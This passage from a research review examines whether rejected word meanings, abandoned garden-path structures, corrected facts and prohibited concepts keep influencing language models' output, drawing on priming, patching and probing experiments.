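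If word association causes the leakage, "crane" should produce about as many bird-like names when it appears only in the company's address, such as 12 Crane Street, as when the crane is the thing being named. If the bird reading of the request has an effect of its own, the names should be more bird-like when the crane is being named. None of the leakage experiments makes this comparison or includes a control that uses a different word with the same meaning, such as "hoist" for "crane".

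Word association also couldn't explain any influence of the rejected grouping in the deletion request, because both groupings of "drafts and notes from March" contain exactly the same words.

### Priming with ambiguous words

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) used a better control for this problem, taken from psycholinguistics, with two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Vicuna. It adapted the word-meaning priming experiment in which Rodd and colleagues found that people tend to return to a meaning they have recently encountered.

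Each chatbot first received 44 sentences. Thirteen of them used an ambiguous word in one of its meanings, as in "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm". Another 13 had a synonym in place of the ambiguous word, such as "job" for "post", and the other 18 were fillers. The chatbot then had to give an associated word for each of 39 ambiguous words, a third of which had no related sentence. The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often the answer fitted the meaning in question, such as "work" for "post":

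| Earlier sentence | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| With the ambiguous word ("post") | 53% | 32% |
| With a synonym ("job") | 38% | 19% |
| None | 33% | 15% |

The sentences with "post" and "job" mean the same thing, so the difference between their effects must come from having met the word "post" used to mean a job. However, job is the selected meaning of "post" here and mail is the rejected one, so the experiment shows that a selected meaning has a lasting effect. If the mail meaning also lingered, it would have worked against the result. Researchers could test for this by keeping the same sentences and checking whether "post" leads to more words about letters and stamps than "job" does in an unrelated piece of writing.

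Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, repeated the priming test with 20 models and a large group of people, using only one trial per conversation. Llama-3.1-70B gave the primed meaning 52% of the time after the ambiguous word and 38% after the synonym, compared with 20% and 18% for people. Models and people differed more in this experiment than in any of the study's other nine. This may be partly because a transformer, unlike a person, keeps its states for every word of the earlier sentence.

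More recent work on priming has studied other questions. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) tested seven base models on sentence structure rather than word meaning. They found that completions that reused an earlier sentence's structure also repeated more of its words and were closer to it in meaning. If the same happens with rejected readings, it may be hard to tell a leaked meaning from a leaked structure.

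*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which examines the repetition of whole words, reports that the effect of repetition in base models stayed the same however much text came in between. In some instruction-tuned models, however, the earlier occurrence interfered with the later one. A rejected meaning might therefore also interfere with related words in an assistant, as it did with "prune" and "fruit" in people.

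### Images that show both meanings

The most striking examples of unintended meanings once came from image generators. Given a word such as "bat", some drew both the animal and the sports equipment in one picture. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) documented this in OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The paper also reported that properties could spread between objects, so that a request for a zebra and a street produced a zebra next to a zebra crossing.

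In *Schrödinger's Bat*, White and Cotterell (2022) looked for the cause in Stable Diffusion, a similar system. Such systems convert the prompt into vectors and then generate an image from them. When the researchers added the vectors for two words, the system could draw both things. They proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word is already such a sum, with one part for each meaning. In the language model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, by contrast, a blend of two countries turned into one country or the other by the middle layers.

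Later image generators still did this occasionally. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, gave 11 open systems 171 ambiguous words and generated 50 images per word with each. Human judges saw more than one meaning in about 5% of the images, and larger systems did no better than smaller ones. But every prompt was a single word, such as "bat", so neither meaning was wrong, and drawing both was a reasonable response to the prompt rather than the effect of a rejected reading.

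Kaskov and colleagues also tested words that are clear in Russian but ambiguous in English. The Russian word for a romantic date, for example, cannot mean the fruit, but the image generator received only the English translation and could draw the fruit instead. After automatic translation, half of the images showed a meaning the user had not asked for. That share fell to 22% when a language model added detail to the Russian prompt before translation.

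Newer image generators can use context well. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), all the generators tested identified the intended meaning of a prompt even when the vector for each word contained no information about the other words. Properties still spread from one object to another, though, and *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2026) reduced this by weakening the attention between the objects. This leakage is between things the user asked for, so it is closer to the example of liking yellow than to the crane example.

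The double images don't transfer easily to text because image generators and language models produce their output differently. The image generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine the whole picture over many steps, so they can draw an animal in one corner and a baseball bat in another. A language model picks one token at a time, so even if its probabilities reflect both meanings of "crane", it can put only one name, such as Heron, first on the list.

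## Does an abandoned sentence structure affect what a model writes next?

A green envelope after "the green light" could come from a rejected meaning or from plain word association, and the leakage experiments can't separate the two. Sentence structure makes this easier. A model can read a garden-path sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", at first treat the deer as the object of "hunted", and then go on to an unrelated sentence about a nurse and a baby. If the abandoned structure affects that second sentence, associations with deer or hunting are an unlikely cause. Ding ran this experiment on open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Most other researchers have asked models about the garden-path sentence itself.

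### Do models recover from garden paths?

In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 24 of the sentences that Christianson and colleagues had used with people. They presented each sentence in five pieces, asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" after each piece, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". All four models still leaned towards "yes" after "ran" had ruled out the misreading. Adding a comma after "hunted" made three of the four answer significantly more questions correctly. The comma doesn't change the story, so the misleading grammar must have caused some of the errors. A general tendency to say "yes" may have caused others, since all the models were right when asked whether the deer ran, where the correct answer was "yes".

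Newer models also make this mistake. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested several model families, and the best model, o1-preview, answered 78% of the questions correctly. They also asked models to split each sentence in two, so the deer sentence should become "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models did this correctly more than 90% of the time when the clauses came in the opposite order, and all of them did worse on garden paths. The image generator DALL-E 3 had similar trouble, and for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" it drew the boy washing the dog.

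In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) then compared garden paths with other difficult sentences. GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, got 93.7% right on the other types but only 46.8% on garden paths, and 32% on sentences like the one about the deer. When it reasoned more before answering, its score on sentences like that one rose to 87%. Most other reasoning models gained far less on these sentences, and several small ones got worse. The researchers suspect that garden paths are hard because the model has to discard a wrong interpretation, whereas the other sentences mainly strain working memory, but they leave that idea to future work.

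None of this shows that a rejected reading steers a model, because a model that answers "yes", like some of the human readers, may never have rejected the misreading. A better test would measure what the model writes after it has abandoned the misreading.

### The sentences and their controls

Ding adapted the experiment in which van Gompel and colleagues found that people produced more sentences with objects after a garden path. The model first reads one sentence, the prime. Then comes the target, an unrelated sentence, and the experiment measures how the prime changes the model's predictions there. The main set contains 93 garden-path sentences, each with several variants:

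| Prime | Sentence | Role of "the deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Looks like the object of "hunted", but is the subject of "ran" |
| With a comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Subject from the start |
| "Slept" | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | Subject, because "slept" can't take an object |
| "Slept" with a comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Subject |
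| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | Object |

Each prime came before 78 to 92 targets, none of which shared a content word with it. This matters because, as Pucci and colleagues found, a model that reuses a structure also tends to reuse words. For a target about a nurse, the main measure is

$$L = \ln P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \ln P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

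The two strings differ only in the position of the comma. In the first, the nurse washes the baby, and in the second, "the baby" starts a new clause. A higher $L$ means a stronger preference for making "the baby" the object of the verb.

If $L$ is higher after the garden path than after the version with a comma, the reason could be the abandoned structure or just the missing comma. If it is higher than after the "slept" version, the reason could be the verb. Ding therefore combined four primes:

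$$A = (L_{\text{garden path}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{comma}} - L_{\text{slept, comma}})$$

Suppose a missing comma raises $L$ by $c$, the verb "hunted" raises it by $v$, and the abandoned structure raises it by $a$. Both sentences in the first bracket lack a comma, so $c$ cancels and $v + a$ remains. Both sentences in the second bracket have a comma, so only $v$ remains. The difference between the brackets is $a$, which Ding calls the residue. Replacing the garden-path sentence with the real-object sentence gives the effect of a structure that is never abandoned, which serves as a benchmark for the residue.

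The calculation assumes that the effects of the comma and the verb add up. If leaving out a comma has an extra effect after verbs that can take an object, the formula will count that effect as residue too.

### The residue

The residue was positive in all 22 models in the main experiment, and reliably above zero in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats, which doubles the odds of making the baby an object, for example by raising the probability from 50% to 67%. The structure that the sentence had ruled out kept 76% of the influence it would have had if the baby had really been an object.

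Ding held back another 48 sentences until the method of analysis was fixed. The residue was positive in all 22 models here too, but the median was only 0.36 nats. Half of these sentences used verbs that made the models less likely to expect an object, which may explain the smaller effect. On the sentences from Christianson and colleagues, with two more models added, the median was 1.05 nats.

The residue doesn't consistently shrink as models get larger. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was 0.86 nats with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.27 with 3 billion, 0.90 with 7 billion and 0.61 with 32 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model as an assistant, doesn't seem to remove it either. After tuning, the residue rose from 0.90 to 1.11 nats in Qwen2.5-7B, though the margins of error overlap, and from 1.04 to 1.68 in Qwen3-8B on the sentences from Christianson and colleagues.

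A change in $L$ is a change in probabilities, which may not visibly affect what a model writes. So Ding also had 12 models continue fragments such as "While the nurse washed" and counted how often the continuation gave the verb an object. Ding used a set of rules to count them, because software that analyses sentence structure also makes mistakes on garden paths. After the same subtractions, the share of continuations with an object was 5.0 percentage points higher on average, a difference that is detectable over many thousands of continuations but not in any one text. The effect appeared in 11 of the 12 models, and in all 12 with slightly better rules.

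The effect was much weaker for another kind of garden path, "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", where "the solution" first looks like the thing the student forgot. The average residue was 0.03 nats, and it was positive in 19 of 22 models. The targets were still sentences like the one about the nurse, which have a different structure. Even sentences where "forgot" really does have an object shifted the targets by only 0.03 to 0.20 nats, so the experiment had little chance of finding a large effect.

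### Habits and word strings

A model that reads "While the man hunted the deer ran" may only pick up that this writer leaves out commas after verbs like "hunted". It would then assign a higher probability to a missing comma after "washed" in the nurse sentence, which would raise $L$ without any influence from an abandoned structure. Ding tested this with primes such as "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", where the comma is still missing but "they" can't be an object. If the residue came only from a punctuation habit, these sentences should have had the same effect as the garden paths.

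With these primes and a matching "slept" version as the comparison, the garden paths still raised $L$ by 0.47 nats on average, and the difference was positive in all 22 models. About two thirds of the residue therefore depends on a noun phrase that could have been an object. Ding attributes the remaining third to the object that models expect after "hunted", whether or not one appears, but a punctuation habit could explain it equally well.

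The model may also be copying a pattern of neighbouring words. "Hunted the deer" looks like "washed the baby", regardless of the rest of the sentence. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the same three words appear together, but the deer can't be the object. The median effect of these passive sentences was just 12% of the garden-path residue.

This control works less well for some of the stronger models. The passive sentences had 45% of the effect of the garden paths in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in the two Qwen2.5-7B models. These models seem to respond to "hunted the deer" as a verb with its object even where the grammar never allowed it, much as people who heard "John began to tire" briefly activated the "wheel" meaning of "tire". A reading the sentence never allowed does not count as rejected here, so part of what looks like an abandoned structure in these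 models may come from a few words that would suggest an object in any sentence.

### An effect in the opposite direction

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people reuse a structure they have just encountered, which *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) summarises in relation to language models. The first is that the structure stays active for a while. The second is that people learn from their prediction errors, so an unexpected structure changes their expectations more than an expected one. The two processes may operate together.

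Both accounts predict that people will reuse the structure of an ordinary sentence, but their predictions differ for garden paths. If the first structure stays active, the model should write more objects. If the model learns from its error, it should write fewer, because it expected an object and "ran" showed there was none.

Ding found signs of both effects. The second appears mostly in another measure, the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", which is high when a model treats "the baby" as the object of "washed". The residue should therefore raise this surprisal, while learning from the deer sentence should lower it. The net effect was close to zero, at 0.05 nats. Surprisal rose reliably in five models and fell reliably in four.

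The differences between primes suggest that the average was near zero because two effects cancelled out, not because the prime had no effect on this measure. In all 22 models, the residue was larger on both measures when the model had strongly predicted an object after the first verb. In 21 of the 22, the residue in the surprisal of "cried" was smaller when the surprisal of "ran" had been higher. Ding then kept "While the man hunted the deer" the same and changed only what followed. More surprising continuations again lowered the surprisal of "cried" in the three models where the earlier analysis had pointed to learning from error, but made almost no difference in two models where it had not.

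The model's weights don't change between the two sentences, so "learning" here just means that the model adjusts to the text in its context. Ding calls this an adaptation towards the correct structure. Because of this adaptation, an experiment that measured only the surprisal of "cried" might have found no sign of the rejected reading.

### Why the original comparison reverses

Ding reports that people in the first experiment by van Gompel and colleagues gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time after garden paths and 29.1% of the time after the versions with a comma. Language models often showed the opposite pattern. Garden paths reliably raised the share of continuations with an object in only 4 of the 12 models that wrote continuations, and significantly lowered it in 7 of the 8 Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the share fell by 17.6 points.

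After reading a garden-path sentence about a deer, a model may continue "While the nurse washed" with "the baby cried" and no comma, which creates another garden path. Up to 29% of continuations did this after a garden path, compared with 0.2% to 2.4% after a sentence with a comma. These continuations count as having no object, so they hide the lingering effect of the abandoned structure. People in the original study completed the sentences aloud, and speech has no commas to copy.

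When Ding left these continuations out, the comparison became positive in all 12 models, with a median of 10 points. That figure is probably too high. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations contain an object and 20 others are new garden paths. Dropping the 20 raises the share with an object from 40% to 50%, even though the model wrote no more objects. The estimate of 5.0 points is safer because it includes every type of continuation and uses the "slept" sentences to account for the missing comma.

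The new garden paths also help address a problem with the human experiments, which is that some readers may never have given up the misreading. A model that writes "While the nurse washed the baby cried" after the deer sentence has apparently picked up the structure in which the deer is the subject. So the models had at least some access to the correct structure, and the abandoned one still affected their writing.

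### Where the residue comes from

The garden path and the real-object sentence, in which the man hunts the deer, are identical through "the deer", so under the causal rule the model's states at those words are identical too. Only the states at "ran into the woods" can reflect the correction. When the model reaches the nurse sentence, it can draw on the earlier states or the later ones.

Ding used activation patching to find out which it draws on. At every layer, the states of "the deer" in the garden path gave way to the states of the same words from the version with a comma, and the model recomputed the rest of the sentence. For the target, Ding could then mix the two runs. In one condition the model had the new states at "the deer" and the original ones everywhere else. In another it had the original states at "the deer" and the recomputed ones at "ran into the woods". The same replacements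 in the "slept" sentences served as a control. These are the results for six of the nine models:

| Model | Residue in nats | Left after replacing "the deer" | Left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.46 | 65% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 40% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.09 | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.95 | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.61 | 1% | 194% |
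| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.52 | 1% | 189% |

Across all nine models, replacing the states of "the deer" left 37% of the residue. In the two largest models, it left almost none, though the margins of error allow up to about 22%. Replacing the later states left 101%. Most of the residue therefore comes from states the model computed before it reached the correction.

The 101% is an average of results ranging from 74% to 194%. In the two largest models, the residue nearly doubled when the later states no longer reflected a garden path. Ding attributes this to the later states carrying the adaptation towards the correct structure, which normally works against the residue. The residue measured by the surprisal of "cried" fits this explanation, since it rose in every model when the later states changed and fell in every model when the states of "the deer" changed. The explanation fits less well with the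 finding that, in most models, more surprising garden paths had a larger residue in $L$, although a stronger adaptation should have made it smaller.

Replacing states can also damage a model's processing in ways unrelated to the deer's role. To check for this, Ding took the states of "the deer" from the same garden path with "It was a quiet morning" in front of it, where the man still appears to hunt the deer. With these states, 70% to 111% of the residue remained. Only 4% to 47% remained with states from the "slept" sentence without a comma, where the deer is the subject. The deer's role seems to explain the result, which neither the act of replacing states nor information about a comma can account for.

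In two of three models, replacing the states only in the upper half of the layers had no effect, so those models must get the deer's role from lower layers. What a state contains before its final layers can evidently affect later words, so a reading that has disappeared by the last layer may already have influenced them. The same may apply to the blended countries in the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, where a state was still mixed in the early layers and represented only one country in later ones.

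A probe identified from the states whether "the deer" was an object or a subject with 96% to 99% accuracy. But when Ding shifted the states along the direction the probe had found, the shift removed more of the residue than random shifts did in only three of seven models. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how the model uses this information, which is probably spread over several directions.

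Models whose attention runs in both directions can revise how they represent "the deer" after processing "ran". *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) compares three such models with two sizes of GPT-2. On sentences like the one about the deer, the correcting word was harder to predict than in a control sentence, by 6.18 for GPT-2 and 2.51 for the other models. The two figures come from different scoring methods, because a model that can read ahead has already processed the rest of the sentence. The comparison also measures only how hard the correcting word is to predict, not the effect on later text. Nobody seems to have tested whether an abandoned structure still affects later text in a model that can revise its earlier states.

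### How many analyses does a model keep?

Patching shows where a structure persists after the correction, but before the correction a model may represent both structures at once. Hanna and Mueller studied unfinished sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could end there or go on with "was". In Pythia-70m, a very small model, they found that on average more than half of the features that detect objects were active, and so were more than half of those that detect subjects. Turning the subject features up and the object features down to zero made the model favour "was". Changing random features had no such effect, so the model was using the subject and object features to predict the continuation.

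Both structures can therefore affect predictions while the sentence is still open. Slattery and colleagues concluded that people build the correct structure and keep traces of the old one. In a transformer, the two can be held at different positions in the text. In Ding's experiment, the states at "the deer" can contain one structure while the states at "ran" contain the other, so the model doesn't have to carry two complete analyses forward.

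The probability a model gives to a correcting word might seem to show how many analyses the model keeps. If the correct structure was still available, the word should be easier to predict, because its probability is a sum over the analyses, as it is with the meanings of an ambiguous word. These corrections are indeed more predictable for models than people's reading times would suggest. For "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the words around "was" than in a clear version, while GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

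In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested whether the number of analyses a model keeps explains the gap between models and humans. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which are not transformers. These models predict each word from explicit analyses of the sentence so far, so the researchers could set how many to keep, from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer increased the surprise, except that with a single analysis the model did badly on every sentence. Even when they allowed only analyses with the wrong structure, the predicted delays were still far shorter than those of humans.

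A model's surprise at "was" can therefore be only mild even if the model has not kept the right structure as an alternative. Surprise also depends on training. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that models trained further on garden-path sentences can match human reading times. Timkey and colleagues write that the number of analyses people and language models keep is still poorly understood. For studying rejected readings, experiments that change a model's states are more useful than measurements of its surprise at a correction.

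### Why wrong answers don't predict the residue

The sentences that models misunderstood most often were not the ones that left the largest residue. Ding tested this with the sentences from Christianson and colleagues. The models answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" much more often after the garden path than after the version with a comma, and a longer misleading part made this error more common, as it does in people. But in the ten models that answered the control questions properly, the correlation between wrong answers and residue was between −0.30 and 0.15. Noise is a poor explanation, since both measures gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half (the reliabilities were between 0.77 and 0.98).

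The questions probably also measure guesses about what is plausible. Amouyal and colleagues point out that the accurate answer about the deer is "Not necessarily", so a model's "yes", like a person's, could be a sensible guess. When they gave the same questions to people, plausibility had a stronger effect than grammar. For sentences with a plausible object, like the deer, the effect of the misleading word order wasn't quite significant ($p = 0.065$). How often a verb normally takes an object was also only weakly correlated with people's accuracy (at most 0.19). The residue, by contrast, grows with the probability the model gives to an object after the verb. How plausible an object is and how often the verb takes one can vary independently.

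A model may also use different internal features to answer questions about a sentence than to continue it. Hanna and Mueller compared the two sets of features in Gemma-2-2B on garden-path sentences. The overlap was 0.2% for sentences like the one about the politician and zero for another type of garden path. Many of the features used for answering were unrelated to grammar. Some promoted "yes" and often responded to phrases such as "Of course". Changing the grammatical features directly hardly affected accuracy. The researchers had not identified every feature that mattered, so the real overlap may be larger, but the accuracy result doesn't depend on a complete list.

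If the same holds for instructions, an assistant could correctly report which reading it chose when asked, even though the rejected reading still affects what it writes. It could also misdescribe the instruction without the rejected reading having any effect on its later writing.

### How far this is from an instruction

The evidence that the residue comes from the states of "the deer" rests on patching in nine of the models. Ding also tried to strengthen the misreading without changing any states, using sentences such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn" to make the model expect an object after "hunted". Ding decided in advance that the test would count only if this expectation rose in more than 70% of the sentence sets. It rose in only 48% to 64% of them, so the result can't support or contradict the main finding.

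Ding chose the formula for the residue after seeing results from the first two models. This would be a serious weakness if Ding had not set sentences aside for later testing. Some predictions also failed on those sentences. The strength of the model's expectation predicted the residue in the surprisal of "cried" in only 6 of 15 models.

All the sentences were in English. The models were all open, because the method needs exact probabilities and access to internal states, and closed commercial models could behave differently. Even the instruction-tuned models received plain text without the usual chat format. They had no user or task, and nothing depended on whether they read "the baby" as an object. An assistant with a reason to avoid the wrong reading might show a smaller or larger effect.

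An instruction can have the same structure as the deer sentence. Suppose a user writes, "While you edit the appendix must stay unchanged." Up to the word "must", this looks like a request to edit the appendix, which the user doesn't want. The residue that Ding measured would make the assistant slightly more likely to give a later verb an object. No one has tested whether it would also make the assistant more likely to edit the appendix.

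In the crane request, as in the deer sentence, the clarification comes after the ambiguous word, so a bird reading at "crane" could also affect later text. But the states at "deer" passed on a grammatical role, and a word's meaning may not carry over as easily to a list of names. The deletion request is less like the deer sentence, because no word rules out either grouping.

Ding also tested statements, such as which day a meeting is on, that a later sentence explicitly corrects. That experiment is about content rather than grammar, so it is closer to what a user would worry about.

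## Does correcting or forbidding something remove its influence?

When an assistant misunderstands a request, the user will usually add something like "I meant the machine, not the bird." This tells the model which reading to act on, but the ambiguous request is still in the conversation, and the correction names the bird, which the request never did. No published experiment seems to have measured how such a correction changes the influence of the rejected reading. The closest evidence comes from studies of texts that correct a fact and prompts that forbid a topic.

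### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

Ding gave nine open models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text continued with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities the models assigned to Thursday and Monday. The 200 items covered ten kinds of fact, including start times, favourite colours and professions.

Mentioning Thursday at all might make it more likely as an answer. The control text therefore mentions it in connection with something else: "The dinner is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The pull of the old value is the difference between the two texts:

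$$R = \left[\ln \frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{meeting}} - \left[\ln \frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{dinner}}$$

The pull was positive in eight of the nine models, ranging from 0.56 to 2.26 nats. In each of those eight, it appeared for at least nine of the ten kinds of fact. A pull of 2.26 nats means the odds of the old value are almost ten times as high as in the control.

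The models may still have usually given the right day. If Monday is 1,000 times as likely as Thursday in the control, a pull of 2 nats toward Thursday still leaves Monday about 135 times as likely. Ding writes that eight of the nine models "still prefer" the old value, but the measure shows only that the old value was more likely after the correction than in the control. The control may also exaggerate the pull because it gives Thursday to the dinner, which could make a model less likely to choose Thursday for the meeting than if the text had just mentioned the day.

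The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a pull of −2.23 nats. Before instruction tuning, the same model had a pull of 1.35. A correction can apparently make the old value less likely than merely mentioning it would, much as practising the verb "prune" made people less likely to think of fruit. But the only other instruction-tuned model in the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a pull of 1.79 in the usual direction, so the experiment provides little evidence about what assistants generally do.

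### How Thursday reaches the answer

To find out where the models got the old value from, Ding blocked attention between particular parts of the text. When the answer could not draw on the correction, the pull rose in all nine models, as it should. Ding then blocked access to the old statement, either from the answer or from the later positions in the text. These are the results for the eight models with a positive pull:

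| Model | Pull in nats | Left after blocking the answer's access | Left after blocking later positions' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 110% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | 164% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | 134% | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | 208% | −3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | 112% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | 48% | −20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 16% | 113% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | −302% | 290% |

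In the first five models, the old value can influence the answer indirectly, through the words that follow the old statement. These words include the correction itself, so the sentence that moves the meeting to Monday may also carry information about Thursday. Blocking the answer's direct access to the old statement even increased the old value's influence in these models, which suggests that this access helps them reject the old value.

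Qwen2.5-7B seems to take the old value directly from the old statement, just as the processing of later text drew directly on the states of "the deer" after a garden path. Llama-3.1-70B seems to use both routes. The percentages for Qwen2.5-32B are extreme because the old value had little influence on it to begin with.

Ding describes the block in the last column as covering all later positions. But if it had cut off the old statement completely, the answer would have had the same information in the corrected text and the control, and the pull would have been zero in every model. The pull stayed at 113% in Qwen2.5-7B, so some access to the old statement must have remained, probably from the answer itself.

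In another test, Ding replaced the states at the old statement with states from a text where the word "Mistake:" came before it, so that the new states could reflect the error from the start. Between 72% and 108% of the pull remained in the eight models, which Ding had not predicted. With the deer, by contrast, replacing the early states removed most of the residue. The old value therefore doesn't persist only because the model computed its states before the correction appeared.

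### Corrections in longer conversations

Models also make outright errors when a text repeatedly updates a value. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that these wrong answers tend to be earlier values of the same item. In all 39 models covered by *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values interfered with recalling new ones more than new values interfered with recalling old ones, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in people. *Learning to Forget* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore the earlier values helps only marginally.

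Models can also keep following a constraint after the user has withdrawn it, which *StateWise* (2026) calls "revocation inertia". In one 8-billion-parameter model, the measured inertia rose from 0.01 to 0.40 as the number of constraints grew. *When Instructions Change* (2026) cites an average performance drop of 39% when a task is spread over several turns. The researchers who measured the drop attribute it to models committing to an answer early and failing to revise it.

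These models have acted on the wrong reading, so their errors aren't evidence that a rejected reading still influences a model. An example in *Nothing to See Here* (2026) is closer to such evidence. A user asked for a Saturday schedule to share with Sam, added a family member's medical appointment and then wrote, "Actually, don't mention that one." GLM-5.2 kept the appointment out of the schedule, but its message to Sam identified the appointment it was leaving out. GPT-5.5 wrote only that it would leave "that" off. When the user asked in the first turn to leave the appointment out, neither model referred to it.

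GLM-5.2 followed the correction in the schedule, but its message defeated the correction's purpose. The withdrawn item clearly affected the text, although this may be due to a tendency to report changes rather than lasting activation of the item.

Corrections can also remove too much. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested ten open models by asking a question, retracting a piece of supporting evidence, and asking again. On one synthetic task, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when other evidence still supported the original answer. If a user withdraws one interpretation of a request, the model may therefore also drop parts of the request that both interpretations share.

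### Telling a model not to mention something

A prohibition resembles the second half of "I meant the machine, not the bird", because it names something that should stay out of the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied whether forbidden concepts remain active. The title refers to a classic finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. They combined 17 concepts with 136 contexts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and presented each context in five conditions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

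| Addition to the prompt | Outputs naming the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| "Include white bear in the description." | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0% | 0.284 |
| A ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" | 0% | 0.282 |
| "Do not mention flowers." | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The drop from 48.3% to zero is measured against prompts that explicitly asked for the concept. Without that request, the model named it only 10% of the time. The zero may be partly a product of the analysis, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke the prohibition. For the direct ban, 375 of 408 outputs remained. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the true rate would be about 8%, not much below the 10% without a ban.

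The remaining outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs written without a ban. For matched prompts, the difference was 0.012 ($d = 0.23$, about a quarter of a standard deviation), a tenth of the difference made by asking for the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati take this as a sign that the concept still influences what the model writes.

The ban on flowers casts doubt on that conclusion. Flowers should have no particular connection with white bears, yet outputs under the flowers ban were more similar to the white bear concept than outputs under the white bear ban, by 0.0115 for matched prompts ($d = 0.26$). Any prohibition may change the style or content of a description enough to raise the similarity a little. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the flowers condition still included outputs that named the white bear. Removing such outputs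 from every condition would show whether the forbidden concept has an effect of its own.

### What the probes detect

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained probes to detect each concept in the model's states. At the positions of the concept's words, the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Layer | Mentioned | Forbidden | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
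| 12 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

In most layers, a concept scores highest when it is mentioned, slightly lower when it is forbidden, and far lower when it is absent. In a full equivalent of the white bear effect, the forbidden concept would score highest, but the researchers found no consistent sign of that.

Some of this result is unavoidable because a prohibition has to name or describe the concept. At layer 0, where each state is still just the token's embedding, the score for a forbidden concept is already 0.80, so the probe must be responding to the words "white bear" themselves. Later layers don't overwrite the residual stream, so a high score in those layers is unsurprising.

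The scores at the last word of the prompt could have been more informative, since they would show what the model carries forward. The ban's effect there was strongest in the early layers and weakened in deeper ones, but the early peak probably comes from word order. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while the request to include it ends with "in the description". At layer 3, the score was 0.67 after the ban but only 0.37 after the request, no higher than the 0.39 when the concept was absent.

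Bans that describe the concept without naming it produced intermediate scores in all three models tested, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. Ramnauth and Scassellati argue that repeated words therefore can't explain the result. But in Mistral-7B, these bans had their largest effect at layer 0, where only the individual tokens can matter. Words such as "arctic" and "mammal" are apparently enough to raise the score.

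A transformer has many attention heads, each of which selects its own information from earlier positions in the text. On average, the heads attended about 16% less to the concept's words when the prompt banned the concept than when it asked for it, but a few in the middle layers attended much more. Two of these also stood out most in a comparison with unrelated bans, though that comparison had only seven pairs of prompts. Perhaps these heads help the model follow the prohibition, but Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and leave open whether the concept's representation contributes to following the instruction or merely accompanies it.

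### When a prohibition takes hold

Experiments that ban a single word show more directly whether a prohibition lowers its probability. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. If $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the ban, the chance that the model uses it anyway is roughly

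$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

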